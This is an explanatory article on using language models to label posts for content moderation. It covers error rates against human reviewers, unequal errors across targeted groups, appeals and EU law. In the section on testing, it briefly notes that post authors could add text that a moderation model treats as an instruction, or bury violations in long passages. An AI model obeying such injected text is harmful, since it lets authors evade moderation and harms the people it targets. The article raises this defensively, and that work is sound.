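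A language model can label a post in seconds, while human review may involve a wait in a queue. If the post is spreading quickly, that delay does harm even if the reviewer labels it correctly. Thomas and colleagues estimate that human labels cost about 100 times as much as a model's. They also argue that models apply a policy more consistently, especially while reviewers are still getting used to a change. Consistency is less of an advantage when the model misapplies the policy, because the same mistake affects everyone.

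Automation could also spare reviewers from looking at violence and abuse all day. Pinterest's model does most of the labelling for measurement, and trained professionals do targeted checks with safeguards for their wellbeing. Neither Dobi and colleagues nor Thomas and colleagues measured whether reviewers were better off.

The benefit depends on which items the model takes over. If it only clears harmless items, as in Google's test, reviewers have fewer items to check but see more disturbing material per hour. To spare them the worst material, a platform has to let the model remove clear violations by itself, and the model will then also remove some posts that broke no rules.

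A model can also help reviewers without replacing them. In a separate two-week trial at Google, a model highlighted words that might break a policy. The reviewers' precision rose by 11 percentage points and their recall by 9, with no significant change in speed. The reviewers were volunteers, and the trial compared their work with what they had done in the previous two weeks, so other changes may have contributed to the gains. Still, a model that performs as well as unaided reviewers may do worse than reviewers who use it.

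### Whether the model makes more errors than people

Whether a silver label may settle a high-stakes case depends on who would otherwise decide it. An expert might review a very popular post, while a post with 20 views might get no review at all. In the second case, a model that finds some violations may be an improvement, provided that its false alarms don't do more harm than catching those violations prevents.

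Only the items that a model and a reviewer label differently can show which of them makes more errors. In Thomas and colleagues' study, the model's labels differed from the human verdicts on 7.4% of comments, and the researchers judged 100 of these differences for each of four policies.

| Policy | Human verdict right | Model right | Too little context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43% | 49% | 8% |
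| Harassment | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| Election misinformation | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Violent extremism | 50% | 34% | 16% |

With 100 items per policy, even the largest of these gaps could be due to chance, and the researchers were not trained policy experts. Some errors were typical of either the reviewers or the model, however. A reviewer apparently missed a numerical Nazi code that the model recognised, while the model flagged COVID-19 misinformation under a policy that covered only elections.

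The model is from 2023, and newer ones may do better. In Pinterest's later tests, the best single models matched or slightly exceeded one ordinary reviewer's F1 score but scored below a three-person vote. These results support replacing a single reviewer in some policy areas, but not a panel or an expert.

A test may also understate the model's error rate once authors try to get around the model. Thomas and colleagues warn that an author could add text that the model treats as an instruction, or hide a short violation in a long harmless passage. A gold set of ordinary posts wouldn't measure either risk.

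### Unequal errors across groups

A model can have a low average error rate but a much higher rate for some groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on HateCheck, a set of test sentences with gold labels. They used 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, and changed only the group each sentence mentioned, so any difference between groups came from the group's name, not from harder sentences.

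All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and harmless items classified correctly) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about six other groups. Judging from the published counts, it missed about 9% of the statements about women and 1% of the others. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points.

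The models' stated reasons suggest that they applied different standards to different groups. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. People could reasonably disagree about whether the sentence attacks a group, but the label shouldn't depend on which group the sentence names. Hy4's reasons showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that it missed for women.

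Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't clearly reduce the gap for women. It also made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants, because the definition doesn't mention immigration status, and the gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Sending low-confidence labels to people wouldn't solve the problem either, because the models were about equally confident in their errors across groups.

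The four models all came from Chinese companies, and artificial English sentences may not represent real posts. But other studies also find unequal errors. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human raters of social media comments. The models differed from people in how readily they called comments hateful and in how the targeted group affected their ratings. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful, with a correlation of 0.52. Replacing a model with a newer one could therefore change which posts a platform removes.

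A team can't assume that its own labeller will disadvantage the same groups. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they were most accurate on content about women. One service received 200 toxic and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people and flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of the texts it flagged were harmless. According to *PersonaHate* (2026), the safety model Llama Guard 3 found 85% of hateful texts about religion but 73% of those about sexuality. Those texts were not matched, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

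Dialect and language matter too. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer, were about 4% less accurate on African American Language than on matching texts in mainstream English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that one moderation model covers 119 languages, but that multilingual safety data often consists of machine translations from English. It also cites a test in 28 languages in which models struggled to recognise context-dependent harm, such as microaggressions.

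Human reviewers are biased too, which is a good reason to test reviewers and models on the same items. Wang and Song didn't do this. A model's bias may be easier to measure, because a team can run thousands of matched sentences through the model. But a platform that uses one model applies the same bias to every post, whereas different reviewers' biases may partly cancel out.

### How many gold items each group needs

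Suppose a model finds 95% of violations aimed at one group and 90% of those aimed at another. Violations aimed at the second group are then twice as likely to stay online. With 50 gold violations per group, the model would miss two or three for the first group and five for the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard test, a team would need about 430 gold violations per group. If 2% of items were violations, a random sample would need nearly 22,000 items about each group to include that many.

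A team can reduce this number by sampling more of the risky items, or by using sentences that differ only in the group's name. Such sentences are easy to write but don't show how the model handles the slang and context of real posts, so a team needs some of both.

A gap between groups can also come from the mix of items in the test. In Wang and Song's study, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Only 13 false alarms produced this rate, and eight were for slurs that members of the group use among themselves. HateCheck includes such slurs only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The false alarms still matter, since they would silence people for using their own group's language, but the remedy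 is a clearer rule on reclaimed slurs.

### Finding and reversing errors

People whose posts a platform removes can complain, but many won't. Suppose the invented platform removes all 244 popular items that its model flags, of which 199 are harmless, and a fifth of the people who posted the harmless ones complain. If no one else complains and the platform decides every complaint correctly, it restores 40 posts. It would then have reversed 16% of its removals, although 82% were wrong. A low reversal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model works well. The platform needs people to check random samples of both removed and cleared items.

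Misses are harder to find through complaints, because the post's author has no reason to object and the victim may not know about the post. Some errors are also impossible to undo. Restoring a post about an election after the vote is too late for the post to serve its purpose, and removing a threat doesn't help someone who has already fled home because of it.

When an error is reversible, a good record helps correct it. Meta stores the evidence behind each decision, any rule that matched, and the versions of the rules, prompt and context. If a rule turns out to be wrong, engineers can use such records to find the other decisions it affected. Reviewers rarely leave such complete records. The record has to identify the exact version used, because retraining a small classifier can change individual decisions even when its accuracy stays the same.

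An appeal also needs someone independent to decide it. Thomas and colleagues advise against sending appeals back to the model that made the decision, because it may repeat its mistake. A different model may make the same mistake. A reviewer who sees the first decision may follow it, so the reviewer should read the post and the author's explanation before seeing that decision.

### What European law requires

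Three EU laws set conditions for automated decisions. The Digital Services Act (DSA; final text from the Council of the European Union) covers services that host users' content. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers personal data. The AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including the data rules in *Article 10* and the oversight rules in *Article 14*. The European Commission's online guide to the Act has a page on each article.

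| Article | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DSA 17 | A hosting service removes or demotes content, restricts payments or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms | Clear and specific reasons, including any use of automated means |
| DSA 20 | A user complains to an online platform about such a decision, or about its response to a report | A free complaint system, open for at least six months after the decision; qualified staff supervise the outcome, which can't rest solely on automated means |
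| GDPR 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person | A contract must make the decision necessary, a law must authorise it, or the person must explicitly consent; safeguards apply |
| AI Act 10 | A high-risk system uses data for training, validation or testing | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible for the purpose |
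| AI Act 14 | A high-risk system is in use | A design that lets people understand its limits, override its output and stop it |

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows a platform to use a silver label to make the first decision about a post, as long as the author gets reasons (Article 17) and can complain (Article 20). Article 17 doesn't apply to deceptive bulk advertising or when the service has no contact details for the user. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20, which also lets people who report a post challenge a decision to leave it up.

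Platforms also have to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. The DSA doesn't require a breakdown by dialect or targeted group, so a platform could comply without revealing a gap like the one Wang and Song found for women.

Article 22 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Removing one post may not qualify, but closing an account that provides someone's income is more likely to. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Even tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, so a clinic couldn't simply let a model decide alone who gets treatment for depression. Eduverse's *Automated individual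 decision-making* notes that Article 22 remains in force in the EU but the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D.

The AI Act's high-risk list includes recruitment and emergency patient triage, but not ordinary content moderation. Article 10 doesn't prohibit silver labels as training data, but a provider that uses them must still meet the quality requirements, which is difficult without enough gold labels to find the errors. Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to confirm each output. For remote biometric identification, however, at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses are exempt.

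The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act so that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

A common objection to oversight rules is that a person may approve whatever the model suggests. Article 14 addresses this by requiring providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address causes such as the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. An overseer who knows about the bias but has ten seconds per case may still approve everything. The planted errors that can reveal anchoring would also reveal this automatic approval.

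### A disputed popular post

Suppose a post in the invented platform's high-traffic tier quotes a slur to criticise it. The language model flags the post, and the platform immediately makes it less visible. The author complains, and an ordinary reviewer decides that the post is allowed.

Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of the 45 violations among the popular posts the model flagged and correctly clears 95% of the 199 harmless ones. They would clear about 189 harmless posts and four or five violations, so a cleared post would have about a 2% chance of being a violation. If the same posts are difficult for both the reviewer and the model, and the reviewer misses 30% of the violations, the chance rises to about 7%. Both figures are below the 10% threshold for a team that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the platform should restore the post's visibility.

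The complaint itself is weak evidence, because people who post real violations complain too. The poster's explanation may be more useful, especially for a quoted slur. In Wang and Song's tests, MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it, even though it sometimes identified the quotation in its stated reasons.

Under the DSA, the platform must tell the author why it reduced the post's visibility and what role the model played. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse the decision without undue delay. A second review is still worthwhile because the post is so popular. An expert should read the post and the author's explanation without seeing either earlier verdict.

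If the expert finds a violation, the platform can remove the post and explain which rule it broke. The author can complain again or go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't impose a binding settlement. If the expert agrees with the reviewer, the team should check other flagged posts that quote slurs, because the same error has probably affected authors who didn't complain.

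If the post instead gave someone's home address and called for an attack, the platform should hide it on the model's flag alone until the expert decides. Hiding the post for a few hours by mistake would do much less harm than leaving up a real threat. But the flag wouldn't justify permanently closing the author's account before a person had examined the case.
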